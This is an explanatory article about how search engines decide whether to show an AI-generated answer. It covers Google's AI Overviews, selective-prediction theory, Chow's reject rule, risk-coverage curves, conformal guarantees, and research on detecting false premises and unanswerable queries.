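# Deciding when a search engine should show no AI-generated answer

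## What it means for a search page to withhold a generated answer

A search engine takes the words a person types, called the query, and returns a ranked list of web pages. Several search engines now also show a generated answer above or among the links. A language model, which is software trained to produce prose, writes this answer for that query. Google's version, the AI Overview, began in May 2023 as an opt-in experiment called Search Generative Experience (SGE) and reached ordinary users in the United States a year later. *Explaining AI Overviews* (Rijo, 2026) reports that it served more than 2 billion people a month by August 2026.

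Many searches get no AI-generated answer. For each query, the search engine's software decides whether to show one, a decision called the trigger. If the answer is withheld, the user gets a links-only page, which has ranked links plus any older search features that apply, such as a map or a sports score. Coverage is the share of queries that get a generated answer. Users have little control over it. Common Sense Media, a US nonprofit that reviews media for families, says in its risk assessment *Google Search* that people cannot switch AI Overviews off.

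### From query to answer

A language model on its own writes from patterns in its training text, which may be old or wrong. Search companies therefore use retrieval-augmented generation, also called grounding, which Google describes in a guide for website owners. The search engine fetches relevant pages from its index, and the model writes from their contents. The model may also generate related searches, which Google calls query fan-out. If someone asks how to fix a lawn full of weeds, the extra searches might cover the best herbicides and ways to remove weeds without chemicals.

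Google published a fuller account in November 2026, which *Google Explains How Links Are Selected & Shown In AI Overviews* (Schwartz, 2026) quotes at length. For an AI Overview, Google's system checks that the ranked results are relevant to the query and passes snippets from them to the model. The model writes a response from this material and links to pages that support it. Display software then selects which links to show and how to lay them out. Google also runs checks before the response appears.

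So the order is query, retrieval, writing, display, and a company can stop the process after any of the steps before display.

### Three places to stop

Take an invented query, "is it safe to swim in Lake Orrin today", about an imaginary lake with two public beaches.

Before retrieval, the software has only the words of the query. In the lake query, "safe" and "swim" suggest a health question, and "today" suggests that last month's answer will not do. A cautious rule would block the answer on those grounds alone. Such a rule saves the company the cost of retrieval and writing, and it suits subjects on which no draft would be acceptable. *A new way to search with generative AI* (Venkatachary, 2023) gives the example of self-harm queries, for which SGE wrote nothing and Google put hotline resources at the top of the page. But a rule based only on the query is blunt, because it would block the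 lake answer whether or not the county had just published a water test.

Suppose the query passes, and the search engine fetches a tourist board's page praising the beaches, a county notice from last July reporting clean water, and a forum thread in which somebody complains of green scum. All are relevant, but none gives today's condition. Researchers say retrieved text provides sufficient context when it contains enough information to answer the question. These pages do not contain enough, so a check on them should withhold the answer. If the county had posted a result at eight that morning, the same check should have let the query through. The difference between relevance and sufficiency matters because the test Google describes for this step is for relevance.

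Now suppose that the county did post a result, but only for the north beach. The model writes "Yes, Lake Orrin is safe for swimming today" and links to the notice. A check on the draft compares each claim with the pages it cites. A claim is supported if those pages confirm it, and this one is unsupported because the notice covers only the north beach. Unsupported claims are common enough to make the check worthwhile. *Over 10 percent of factual claims in Google’s AI search summaries* (Petrova, 2026) describes an analysis in which about one claim in nine lacked support in its sources.

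Checking the draft takes the most computation and time, because the system has already completed every earlier step while the user waits. But it tests the actual words the user would read, and the system could still correct the sentence by narrowing it to the north beach, then show it. If the county's own test was wrong, the draft can be false even though the cited page fully supports it, so comparing the two won't reveal the error.

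Failures occur at all these places. Google (2024) attributed the early errors of AI Overviews to misread queries, a shortage of good information and misread language on web pages.

A check of this kind typically produces a confidence score, and the system withholds its answer when the score falls below a threshold. The theory of systems that may decline to answer when they are likely to be wrong is called selective prediction. Its central measure is selective risk, the error rate among the queries the system answers. In a hypothetical example, a system answers 600 of 1,000 queries and gets 30 wrong. Its coverage, the share of queries it answers, is 60%, and its selective risk is 30/600, or 5%. After engineers raise the threshold, the system answers 400 of the queries and gets 8 wrong, so its coverage is 40% and its selective risk is 2%. The change prevents 22 wrong answers and removes 178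 right ones. Whether that is a good trade depends on how much harm a wrong answer does and how well the links serve the people who lost a right one.

### What the user has left

A chatbot that declines a question usually leaves the user with an apology and perhaps a suggestion to look elsewhere. A search page that withholds its summary still shows links, so the swimmer can open the county's notice. This is true even of AI Mode, Google's separate conversational search, which looks like a chatbot and answers far more queries than AI Overviews were designed to. According to Google's *AI Overviews and the AI Mode experiment in Search* (2025), AI Mode generally shows web results instead when confidence in the quality of a response is not high, so in those cases it withholds an answer rather than refusing the query.

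Withholding therefore leaves the user with less work than refusal does, but the user still has to pick a link, read the page and judge it, and the tourist board may well rank above the county. Each summary should be compared with the specific links that would replace it, which are sometimes poor.

A links-only page may still contain a direct answer in the form of a featured snippet, a passage that Google copies from one web page and shows prominently among the results. Snippets raised the question of whether a search engine should put one answer forward at all years before generated answers did. A snippet repeats one source, including its mistakes, whereas a generated answer can combine several pages into a claim that none of them makes. Venkatachary warned that a snippet and a generated answer could appear on the same page and contradict each other. In 2024 Google reported that its tests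 found AI Overviews about as accurate as featured snippets, but that comparison does not show how accurate either one is.

Companies can also shorten an answer instead of withholding it. A shorter answer makes fewer claims, so it has fewer chances of error, but it may leave out a qualification it needs to be true, such as "north beach only".

Search engines can add a warning to a generated answer. Google's help page *Find information in faster & easier ways with AI Overviews* says the summaries "can and will make mistakes". According to Google's *AI Overviews and AI Mode in Search* (2025), the overviews for many health and money queries also advise people to consult an expert or verify what they have read. These warnings have to counter a tendency that Venkatachary reported in human evaluators, who were more likely to trust fluent, conversational responses and less likely to catch the errors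 in them.

A search engine can also collapse the answer, so that the user sees a few lines and must press "Show more" for the rest. Google has lately moved the other way. Schwartz (2026) reported in August, in *Google is dynamically expanding AI Overviews for some queries*, that Google had begun opening some overviews in full depending on the query, which pushes the links further down. By November it was doing so for all searches for definitions (Schwartz, 2026, *Google Search Expanding AI Overview Definitions By Default*). The same month, Schwartz (2026) reported in *Google AI Overviews For Brands Move To Right Column* that Google had moved the overview to the right-hand column for many brand names. Coverage doesn't reflect these differences, because a collapsed summary and one that fills the screen each count as one answered query.

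Finally, a company can show an answer only when the user asks for one. AI Mode works this way, since people must click to enter it. People who want only links don't see an answer, but those who ask for one still face the same risk of error.

### Five reasons to withhold

The first reason to withhold an answer is a data void, a query for which the web holds little or no reliable material. Michael Golebiewski of Microsoft coined the term in 2018. Data & Society's *Data Voids* (2018) gives the example of underwater basket weaving. Far fewer people search for it or write about it than basketball, so a search engine has much less to work with. A data void can still return results, so a simple count of matching pages is a weak test. Golebiewski and boyd (2019), in *Data Voids*, describe how manipulators fill a void with falsehoods before anyone else writes on the subject, sometimes after coining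 a new phrase and pushing it into the news so that people will search for it. Manipulators can also exploit old terms that careful writers have abandoned. Withholding an answer has limited benefit in these cases, because the remaining links lead to the same bad pages, but it keeps the search engine from presenting a fluent summary of those pages under its own name.

The query itself can also be the problem. Some queries are garbled or nonsensical. Others are false-premise queries, which assume something untrue, so no direct answer can be right. For example, "Why did the county close Lake Orrin in 2019?" has a false premise if the lake never closed. A model that tries to explain the closure will tend to find something that sounds like an explanation. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Rolls Out Updates To The Search Generative Experience Including Algorithm Improvements* (2023) quotes Google's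 admission in September 2023 that it could give a response that "unfortunately appears to validate said premise". Telling the user that the lake did not close is better than withholding an answer, but it requires good evidence, and pages seldom record that something did not happen.

Some facts change by the hour, such as election counts, wildfire boundaries and the water at Lake Orrin. A summary of them can be wrong by the time someone reads it, even when many good sources agree. In its March 2025 document, Google named current events and breaking stories as topics on which AI Overviews might not appear. This reason for withholding an answer overlaps with data voids, since Golebiewski and boyd count breaking news as one kind of void, in which people search for a new term before reliable reporting on it exists. That void closes once reliable reports are published, but waiting does not solve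 the problem for a wildfire boundary, because the boundary keeps changing.

A fourth consideration is the harm that an error would do. High-stakes queries concern health, money, safety or civic matters. Google calls such topics "Your Money or Your Life" (YMYL), and since 2022 it has defined them by their potential to cause harm (Search Engine Land, 2022). Search Engine Journal lists the current groups as health or safety; financial security; government, civics and society; and "other". The 2025 revision explicitly named election and voting information. These definitions come from Google's handbook for the people it pays to rate search results, and a page can fall under YMYL without any rule against summarizing it. Google says it sets a higher bar for supporting sources on such queries, but it does not promise to withhold a generated answer.

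High stakes make errors more harmful and can make delay more harmful too, but they don't make an answer more likely to be wrong. Google's *General Guidelines* (2025), its handbook for search raters, mentions a person searching for the symptoms of a heart attack at a critical moment in life. A correct summary at the top of the page would help that person much more than a list of links to compare. The case for withholding generated answers to health queries is strong when confidence in the answer is low, but much weaker as a blanket rule.

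The last reason to withhold an answer is that a summary, even an accurate one, may add nothing to the links. Someone who types the name of a bank wants the bank's website, and a paragraph about the bank is in the way. According to *AI features and your website*, Google's guide for site owners, AI Overviews appear only when they are "additive to classic Search" and often do not trigger. Better models should weaken some of the other reasons, but they do little to weaken this one.

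### What different kinds of evidence can show

A person who sees a links-only page usually cannot tell whether the software found too little material, applied a safety rule or scored the summary as useless. Outside researchers who audit a search engine by running many queries and recording the results have the same problem. They can measure how often answers appear and, with human judges, how often those answers contain errors, but they cannot see the confidence scores or the drafts that the company discarded. Company statements describe the intended rules but are weak evidence of how often the software follows them.

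Decision theory gives a rule for when answering is better than showing only links, but applying it requires someone to estimate the chance of error and the downsides of each choice by other means. Laboratory experiments provide some of these estimates, such as how often a given method detects an unanswerable question or an unsupported sentence. However, the test questions may differ a good deal from what people type into a search box.

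Incidents prove that a failure can happen and show how a company reacted. They are almost useless for estimating how often failures happen, since people share the most absurd answers and ignore the dull wrong ones. To learn how a summary affects readers, researchers need field experiments that hide it from a randomly chosen group and compare that group's behaviour with everyone else's. Even then, clicks and satisfaction are easier to record than whether readers came away with false beliefs. Business records and court documents can show what a company earns or risks by answering more often. They can establish a motive, but showing that the motive affected whether a particular query gets an answer takes internal evidence that companies rarely publish.

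## The theory of when answering beats showing only links

The theory of withholding an answer began with machines that read printed characters. In the 1950s businesses wanted to process checks automatically, but the machines misread smudged and badly printed numerals. In 1957 C. K. Chow worked out when such a machine should reject a character instead of identifying it. A rejected character went to a person or was scanned again. Chow's second paper, in 1970, described the tradeoff between rejections and errors. Agrawala's collection *Machine Recognition of Patterns* (1977) reprints both papers.

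Chow gave a cost to each of three outcomes: a correct reading, a misreading and a rejection. The machine computes the probability of each possible character, takes the likeliest, and rejects it if its probability is below 1 − t, where

t = (cost of rejecting − cost of reading correctly) / (cost of misreading − cost of reading correctly)

No other rule has a lower expected cost, provided that the probabilities are right. That proviso causes much of the trouble in practice.

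### The rule applied to search

A search engine can use the same rule, with the links-only page in place of the human inspector. Let p be the probability that a drafted answer is right. Let a right answer be worth b to the user, let a wrong one cost c, and let the links-only page be worth v. Showing the answer gains b with probability p and loses c with probability 1 − p, so its expected value is

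p × b − (1 − p) × c

The answer should appear when this is greater than v. Collecting the terms in p gives

p > (v + c) / (b + c)

which is Chow's rule with costs of −b, c and −v. All three values are for the whole page, including any links below the answer. The cost c therefore already allows for users who scroll down and catch the mistake, and it would shrink if warnings led more people to check.

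If b is 1 and v is 0.6, the links give the user 60% of the value of a right answer, after subtracting the effort of using them. If a wrong answer does as much harm as a right one does good, c is 1 and the threshold is 1.6/2, or 0.80. The threshold rises to 4.6/5, or 0.92, if the harm is four times as great, and to 50.6/51, or about 0.99, if it is fifty times as great. A question about a film's running time might fall in the first case, and one about a drug's dose in the last.

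The rule can be easier to think about in terms of the highest chance of error it allows, which is (b − v) / (b + c). In the three cases, this limit is 20%, 8% and 0.8%. The numerator is the value a right answer adds beyond the links. For someone who typed the name of a bank to reach its website, a right answer adds nothing, so v equals b and no level of accuracy would justify a summary.

The threshold also depends on the quality of the links. The table gives the threshold for good links, poor links, and links that leave the user worse off than before the search, all with b set to 1.

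| Cost of a wrong answer (c) | Good links (v = 0.6) | Poor links (v = 0.1) | Harmful links (v = −0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.55 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 0.92 | 0.82 | 0.70 |
| 50 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.97 |

Worse links lower the threshold a great deal when the stakes are low and hardly at all when they are high. Bad links are therefore a weak argument for showing a doubtful answer about a drug dose, unless the links would do harm on a similar scale. (In the extreme case, where the links would mislead the user exactly as badly as a wrong answer, v equals −c and the threshold falls to zero.)

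When the links are poor, p tends to be low too, because the model writes from the same pages. The three pages found for the Lake Orrin query are of little use to the swimmer, and a draft based on them is also unlikely to be right about today's water. The case for answering despite poor links is strongest when the search engine has found good evidence but the user would struggle to find or read it, as with a table deep in a long official document.

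### Why one threshold fails

Suppose a company applies a threshold of 0.92 to every question. A question about a film's running time, with c at 1, gets a draft that has an 85% chance of being right, so the draft is withheld. Showing it would be worth 0.85 − 0.15, or 0.70, and the links are worth 0.60, so withholding it loses 0.10. A question about a drug dose, with c at 50, gets a draft that has a 95% chance of being right, so the draft is shown. Its expected value is 0.95 − 2.50, or −1.55, which is 2.15 worse than the links. Raising the threshold to block the drug draft would withhold more film answers worth showing, while lowering it to allow the film draft would let through more drug answers that are worse than the links.

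Setting a separate threshold for each topic is an improvement but still rough, because wrong answers on the same topic can do very different amounts of harm. "How many calories are in a banana" and "how much paracetamol can a toddler have" are both health queries. The harm can even depend on which answer the draft gives. A wrong "yes, it is safe to swim" could make somebody ill, while a wrong "no" would make them miss an afternoon at the beach. If c is 50 for a wrong "yes" and 1 for a wrong "no", a "yes" needs 99% confidence and a "no" needs 80%. The search engine can apply a rule like this only by checking the draft, because it can't tell which answer the model will give before the model writes it.

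*Knowing When Not to Answer* (Abdaljalil, Serpedin and Kurban, 2026) applies a similar asymmetry to software that checks scientific claims. It ranks wrongly supporting a claim as worse than wrongly refuting one, and it sets no penalty for abstaining. Having no penalty would be a poor fit for search. If abstaining carries no penalty and right answers earn no credit, a system can never do better than to abstain every time, so the paper needs a separate requirement on coverage. In the search rule, b and v serve that purpose, because the user loses b − v whenever the search engine withholds an answer that would have been right.

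Separate thresholds can make sense even when the stakes are equal. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that Chow's rule stops giving the best trade-off when the probability estimates contain errors, and proposes a different threshold for each class of data. For example, a search engine might be well calibrated on sport, where 90% of the answers it scores at 0.90 are right, but overconfident on medicine, where only 75% are. A single cut-off would then let through much less reliable medical answers.

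### How to read a risk-coverage curve

A company choosing a threshold needs to know what each setting would do across all its queries. El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, call this the risk-coverage trade-off. Write g(x) = 1 if the system answers query x and 0 if it withholds, and write ℓ(x) = 1 if the draft is wrong and 0 if it is right. With E standing for the average over all queries,

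coverage = E[g(x)]

selective risk = E[ℓ(x) × g(x)] / E[g(x)]

A risk-coverage curve usually has coverage along the bottom and selective risk up the side. At the right end the system answers everything, and the height of the curve is its overall error rate. Raising the threshold moves the system left along the curve. If the confidence score carries no information, withholding removes right and wrong answers in equal proportion and the curve is flat. If the score is perfect and the system is wrong on 10% of queries, the curve stays at zero up to 90% coverage and then climbs to 10%. Real curves fall in between, and a lower curve means a better confidence score.

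Chow found that, under the optimal rule, the first rejections remove the most errors and later ones remove progressively fewer. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, for example, took a network that sorts photographs into a thousand categories and had it decline the images it was least sure of. It answered 91% of test images with a target error rate of 25%, 60% with a target of 10%, 43% with a target of 5%, and 23% with a target of 2%.

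When reading such a curve, the company should compare the error rate the rule tolerates with the error rate among the queries at the margin, not with the average. The marginal rate is the slope of a graph of total errors against queries answered. In the earlier example of 1,000 queries, raising the threshold cut the answers from 600 to 400 and the errors from 30 to 8. If c is 4, the rule tolerates an 8% chance of error. The lower threshold has a selective risk of 5%, which is within that limit, but the 200 queries answered only at that threshold contained 22 errors, or 11%. Answering them is worth 178 − 88, or 90, and showing only links is worth 120, so the company should withhold those answers. If c is 1, answering them is worth 156, and the company should show the answers.

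Many companies would rather set a target than put a number on harm. They might ask for the highest coverage at a 2% error rate, or for the lowest error rate at 40% coverage. *Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification* (2024) treats these as the two standard problems of the field. Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021), in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, proved that both have the same form of solution as Chow's cost-based version: estimate the expected loss on each input, and answer wherever it is below a cut-off. (Inputs exactly at the cut-off may need a coin toss to hit the target.)

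Setting a target still involves a judgment about harm, because any threshold implies a value for c, the harm of a wrong answer. Rearranging the search rule gives c = (p × b − v) / (1 − p), where p is now the threshold. If b is 1 and v is 0.6, a company that answers at 0.70 is acting as if a wrong answer does a third as much harm as a right one does good. At any threshold below 0.60, c is negative, as if wrong answers helped the user. Another problem with a coverage target is that the threshold must drop whenever queries get harder.

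### What a guarantee requires

Everything so far depends on p, and a model's confidence score is often a poor estimate of it. In *When Should LLMs Abstain?*, Şenol (2026) asked eleven language models to rate their own support for an answer before giving it, and states that the threshold applied to these ratings is not a calibrated probability. Raising the threshold from 0.50 to 0.80 barely changed the share of questions answered (94.5% to 93.7%) or the accuracy of those answers (88.5% to 88.8%). An engineer who set this system's threshold to 0.80 because the formula gave that value would therefore get quite different behavior from what the formula describes.

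The alternative is to treat the score as a ranking and find the cut-off by checking answers. Franc and colleagues show that a score that puts queries in the right order is enough for the best rule. Geifman and El-Yaniv's procedure sorts examples with known correct answers by score and tries a cut-off in the middle. It counts the errors above the cut-off and computes the highest true error rate that is still plausible given that count. If this rate is below the target, the procedure lowers the cut-off; otherwise it raises it. It then repeats the test, halving the range of possible cut-offs each time. Because each test could pass by luck, the procedure divides the permitted chance of failure among the steps. With 25,000 examples there are 15 steps.

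The arithmetic is simplest when the check finds no errors. If the true error rate is 1%, the chance that m randomly chosen answers are all correct is 0.99 to the power m, which drops below 5% at m = 299. So checking about 300 answers and finding no errors is enough to certify, with 95% confidence, that the error rate is under 1%. If the check finds one error, the number of answers needed rises to about 470, and with two errors it is about 630.

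The 300 checks must cover answered queries, so at 40% coverage the company has to sample about 750 queries to get them. A system well within the error limit will still often fail, because with a true error rate of 0.5% it has only about a 22% chance of giving 299 right answers in a row. Certifying an error rate of 0.1% takes about 3,000 clean checks. Each group of queries with its own threshold also needs its own sample. To be 95% confident that the certificates for twenty groups all hold, the company needs about 600 clean checks in each group, or 12,000 in total. The checkers must also be right, which is hard to ensure when the sources disagree.

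Reaching a target error rate also requires withholding a minimum share of answers. *Certified Against Which Oracle?* (2026) cites Kotte's result that if a model is wrong at a rate μ and the target is α, a method that works for any distribution of queries must abstain on at least (μ − α) / (1 − α) of them. A system that is wrong 10% of the time must therefore withhold at least 9% of its answers to reach 1%. A perfect error detector would achieve this minimum by withholding only wrong answers, but systems that use real scores must withhold many more. On a set of small photographs, Geifman and El-Yaniv's network was wrong on about 6.5% of images. The formula gives a minimum of 5.5% abstention for a 1% target, but the network had to abstain on 21%.

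### Conformal methods

Conformal prediction is a family of techniques that give guarantees without assuming that the model's probabilities are right. In the common version, a developer takes a calibration set of checked examples and scores how badly each one fits the model's prediction. Suppose the set has 99 examples. If a new example comes from the same source, its score is equally likely to land in any of the 100 places in the ranking, so the developer can use the worst calibration score as a limit that the new example has at most a 1% chance of exceeding.

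The key assumption is exchangeability, which means that shuffling the old and new examples together would not change the probabilities. Independent draws from one fixed population satisfy it.

Conformal prediction originally produced a set of possible labels, which suits a classifier better than a search summary because a right answer can be phrased in too many ways to list. *Certified Against Which Oracle?* describes several adaptations, including one by Mohri and Hashimoto that removes claims from a response until the rest has a guaranteed probability of being factual. For the lake query, this could mean dropping the general claim of safety and keeping the test result for the north beach. Abbasi Yadkori and colleagues instead calibrate a rule for abstaining altogether.

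*Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models* (2026) points out that Abbasi Yadkori and colleagues bound the joint probability that the model answers and is wrong. A system that answers 10 queries in 1,000 and gets all 10 wrong has a joint error rate of 1%, but an error rate of 100% among its answers. The 2026 paper aims for a guarantee on the error rate among the answers given, which is what a person reading a summary would want to know. A company that reports that "fewer than 1% of searches produce a false summary" is giving the joint figure, which can look good simply because the search engine answers few queries.

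### Where the theory breaks down in search

Search queries are not exchangeable, because people search for new events, pages change, and the company updates its model and ranking. Suppose a system has a 1% error rate, and then a storm hits and 5% of its queries are about road closures, which it gets wrong 20% of the time. The overall error rate nearly doubles, to 1.95%, while last month's certificate still lists 1%. *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (2026) tunes its thresholds on held-out questions and does not claim conformal validity when the questions shift. A company can recalibrate often, but by the time it has checked answers about a storm, the people who needed them have already searched. It is safer to withhold the AI answer for queries that look unlike anything in the calibration set, whatever the score.

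Some people write queries to produce an absurd answer. If 0.5% of answers are wrong, someone who tries 1,000 queries will almost certainly find an error and share it. El-Yaniv and Wiener studied a more extreme case, in which an adversary chooses the distribution of inputs after seeing the learning method. They showed that a system can guarantee zero errors and still answer some inputs if there are finitely many candidate rules and one of them is exactly right. The system answers only where all the rules that fit the training data agree, and its coverage grows with more data. But for linear classifiers, a simple and common type with infinitely many candidate rules, they constructed a distribution on which any system that guarantees zero errors must decline every input.

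Language models are much more complicated than linear classifiers, and the right answer often isn't a fixed function of the query. *Agnostic Selective Classification* (Wiener and El-Yaniv, 2011) extended the theory to noisy data by aiming to match the best available rule instead of making no errors, though the exact method is too hard to compute. This evidence doesn't justify demanding perfection from a search engine, nor does it justify expecting a threshold tuned on ordinary traffic to hold against people looking for cases where it fails. People who fill data voids with falsehoods are even harder to guard against because they alter the pages themselves. Several sources may then agree on something false, which can raise the confidence score while lowering the chance that the answer is right.

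The rule can handle rare severe harms in principle, because c is an average over everything that might follow from a wrong answer, but these harms are hard to detect. Suppose that most wrong answers on some subject do 1 unit of harm, but one in 10,000 does 100,000. Then c is about 11, and the threshold rises from 0.80 to 0.97. A reviewer who looked at 300 wrong answers would have only about a 3% chance of seeing a severe case. Certifying a low error rate does not help, since all errors count equally towards that rate. For subjects where a disaster is plausible, someone has to estimate c from outside knowledge, such as medical records of overdoses, or block the whole category, as Google did with self-harm queries in SGE.

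A search engine may also show much the same wrong answer to millions of people. If the harms add up, this does not change the threshold, because the benefits of a right answer multiply by the same number, but it does make more checking worthwhile. If a draft answer has a 90% chance of being right, c is 1 and v is 0.6, showing it unchecked is worth 0.80 per user. Having a person check it first, and replace it with the links if it is wrong, raises the value to 0.96. That gain of 0.16 would not justify a human check on a query that one person types, but it easily would if a million people type it. The threshold should rise when the total harm exceeds the sum of the harms to individual users, for instance when so many people believe a false claim that they start to repeat it to others, or when everyone follows the same wrong evacuation route.

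Because some queries are repeated more than others, a company needs to sample by views as well as by distinct query. A sample of distinct queries gives common and rare queries the same weight, so it can miss that one wrong answer accounts for 2% of everything users see.

Finally, Chow's machine sent its rejected characters to someone who knew that they were rejects. Search users usually can't tell why a summary is missing, so they don't know when to be suspicious of the links because the evidence is thin. They may also rephrase the question until a summary appears. Someone who tries five wordings sees an answer if any of the five scores passes the threshold, so the threshold protects them less than the calibration data would suggest. A short notice such as "few reliable sources cover this" would raise v by helping people judge the links. But if users learn that summaries appear only when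 the confidence score is high, they may check them less, which would raise c. The rule treats b, c and v as fixed, but in search they depend partly on the rule itself.

### Why scoring can reward guessing

The same arithmetic applies to the tests developers use to judge language models. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that most of these tests encourage models to guess. A typical test gives one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess with any chance of being right has a higher expected score than abstaining. In the search rule, c and v are then both zero, so the threshold is zero. Of the ten popular benchmarks the paper examines, nine grade answers as right or wrong and give no credit for abstaining. The tenth gives partial credit, but may still score "I don't know" lower than a fair response that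 contains fabrications.

Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model a confidence target t and deducting t/(1 − t) points for each wrong answer. The penalty is 1 point at a target of 0.5 and 9 points at 0.9, so answering raises the expected score only when the chance of being right exceeds the target. This is the search rule with b = 1 and v = 0. A search engine can offer links instead of an answer, so its threshold should be higher. With a penalty of 9 and links worth 0.6, the threshold rises from 0.90 to 0.96.

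Letting the model search the web does not remove the incentive to guess, because guessing still scores better than abstaining whenever the search fails to turn up a confident answer. The argument doesn't establish how much of actual models' guessing comes from test scores, which are one of several influences on training. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) provides some evidence that rewards matter. It reports that a moderate reward for abstaining during training significantly reduced wrong answers without a severe loss of accuracy, particularly in larger models.

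A search company can withhold a draft answer even if its model is prone to guessing, but it could still reward guessing when it evaluates its own product. Suppose two systems each receive the same 100 queries. The first answers 70 correctly and shows only links for the rest. The second also answers those 70 correctly, but guesses on the other 30 and gets 6 right. If the company counts only correct answers, the guessing system wins by 76 to 70. If it also deducts a point for each wrong answer and gives 0.6 points for each links-only page, the cautious system wins by 88 to 52.

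## Experiments on judging the query and the evidence before an answer is written

Some tests do give credit for declining to answer. Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang (2018), in *Know What You Don't Know*, released SQuAD 2.0, a reading test in which a system gets a question and a paragraph and must either find the answer or report that the paragraph does not contain one. Earlier tests mostly used answerable questions, or unanswerable ones that were easy to spot. For SQuAD 2.0, crowdworkers wrote more than 50,000 unanswerable questions that looked like the answerable ones. A strong system that had scored 86% on the previous version scored 66% on this one. (The score, F1, measures how far the system's words overlap with the right answer.)

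The unanswerable questions in SQuAD 2.0 can't be answered from the paragraph provided, but another text might hold the answer. Other questions have no definite answer anywhere. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2023) introduced SelfAware, a benchmark with 1,032 of these questions, from sites such as Quora, and 2,337 answerable ones.

Researchers often grade a detector by its AUROC, which is the chance that it gives a randomly chosen answerable question a better score than a randomly chosen unanswerable one. Random guessing gets 0.5 and a perfect detector gets 1.

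### Detectors that read only the query

Many search queries are not questions. *Question Answering for Privacy Policies* (2019) describes a sample of 100 real search-engine queries that the Natural Questions benchmark lists as unanswerable. Four were vague, and twenty were not questions, such as "all I want for christmas is you mariah carey tour". Someone who types that query probably wants dates or tickets, which the links provide. A classifier that only separated questions from other queries would prevent some pointless summaries.

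Nonsense can be easy to detect when it involves an invented name. In *Two Axes of LLM Abstention*, Wagner (2026) asked a small language model ordinary factual questions about real countries and invented ones. The model's confidence in its own answers separated the two groups with an AUROC of 0.90, but measuring that confidence requires a draft answer. Wagner's detector, which was trained on the SelfAware dataset and used only the model's internal state after it read the question, reached 0.76. Nonsense made of ordinary words is likely to be harder to detect, because no single word marks it as nonsense.

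Ambiguity is hard to judge from the query alone. "Mercury temperature" could be about a planet or a metal, but if every page the search engine finds is about the planet, the ambiguity may not matter.

Researchers have studied false premises the most. A typical detector lists the assumptions in a question, checks each one, and rejects the question if any fails. In *Don't 'Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About*, Wang, Shwartz and Gonen (2026) tested such methods on both false-premise questions and ordinary ones. Methods that caught more false premises also tended to reject more true ones. On questions built from a database of facts, Google's Gemini 3 Flash with web search rejected 93.7% of the false premises but accepted only 76.3% of the true ones. On questions about cancer, it rejected 96% of the false premises and accepted only 31% of the true ones.

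The detector's errors on true premises matter more in practice because true premises are much more common. Wang and colleagues labelled 100 real chatbot questions by hand and found that about 13 had a false premise, while some benchmarks contain only such questions. With a sample of 100, the true share could plausibly be from 8% to 21%. Suppose 1,000 questions contain one premise each and 130 of the premises are false. At the rates for the database questions, the detector would reject 122 false premises and 206 true ones. At the rates for the cancer questions, it would reject 125 false premises and 600 true ones.

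Wang and colleagues conclude that answering directly, with no premise check, gives the best overall results. That conclusion is weaker for a search engine, which can respond to a suspect premise by showing links. In the theory section, a right answer is worth 1, the links 0.6 and a wrong answer −1. If the model would have answered every true-premise question correctly and every false-premise question wrongly, each false alarm loses 0.4 and each false premise caught gains 1.6. On the database questions, the detector then gains 195 and loses 82, so it is worth using. On the cancer questions, it gains 200 and loses 240, so it is not worth using at these values. But a wrong answer about cancer is surely worse than −1, which could make the detector worth using there too.

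These tests were easier than real use because the detector received each premise already written out. In use it would also have to find the premises in the question, and it could make errors there too. Web search made little difference. Without it, Gemini still rejected 92.3% of the false premises in the database questions and accepted 74% of the true ones.

Detectors that check no facts need less computation, but they are much weaker than they appear on some benchmarks. Wagner found that a simple count of the words used in a question could separate SelfAware's answerable and unanswerable questions with an AUROC of 0.87, because the two groups come from different sources and use different vocabulary. On CREPE, a set of real questions from the Reddit forum "Explain Like I'm Five", the same method reached only 0.59 at detecting false premises. The confidence of five small language models in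 their answers was almost useless there (0.50 to 0.58), since they answered false-premise questions as fluently as sound ones. Detectors based on the models' internal states after reading the question reached 0.69 to 0.78. Wagner then set a threshold on this signal to let through at most 15% of false-premise questions. All five models stayed within that limit on new questions, although one narrowly failed the statistical check meant to guarantee it. For the other four, the threshold also blocked at least three-quarters of the sound questions.

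Without a detector, results vary widely between models. *Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (2026) reports that a language model running on users' own devices abstained on 30.9% of 110 false-premise questions and confidently made up answers to the rest. It refused only 0.7% of 150 answerable questions. Comparable small models had fabrication rates at least 42 percentage points lower.

Classifiers for changing facts are more accurate. In *Will It Still Be True Tomorrow?* (Pletenev, Marina and colleagues, 2025), linguists labelled chatbot users' questions according to whether the answer changes over time. The researchers added synthetic questions and trained a small classifier. Across seven languages, it scored 0.906 on a measure that balances missed cases against false alarms, compared with 0.807 for GPT-4.1 and 0.637 for random guessing.

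Knowing that a fact changes over time does little to show whether a particular answer is right. When Pletenev and colleagues used the classifier's output alone to predict whether a language model had answered correctly, its AUROC was between 0.47 and 0.52 on six benchmarks, where 0.5 is chance. The classifier is more useful for deciding when the next step should require recent pages. But it has only two labels, so it can't show how recent those pages must be. It labels both "Who is the environment minister" and "where is the wildfire now" as changeable, though last week's page would usually do for the minister.

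A classifier for high-stakes topics should also set the threshold that the evidence must pass in a later step. *Beyond Semantic Relevance* (Liu, Yan and colleagues, 2026) suggests this for medical and legal questions, with a threshold of perhaps 0.8 on its evidence score, but does not test different thresholds for different topics. The classifier also has to catch queries with no obvious warning words, such as "Can I mix the two bottles under the sink", which mentions no chemical or illness.

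### Signals in the search results

After retrieval, the search engine has a relevance score for each page. Many modern systems compute this score by turning the query and the page into lists of numbers and measuring how close the lists are. Developers often withhold an answer when the best score is low, which takes little extra computation because the scores already exist.

*The Magnitude Mirage* (Holdcroft, Abdallah and Jatowt, 2026) tested this practice with 11 retrieval systems and 28 datasets. It worked acceptably when the right page only had to match the subject of the query, and badly when the page also had to meet a logical condition or a date. The Lake Orrin query requires a page with the right date, and last July's notice would score well despite being out of date.

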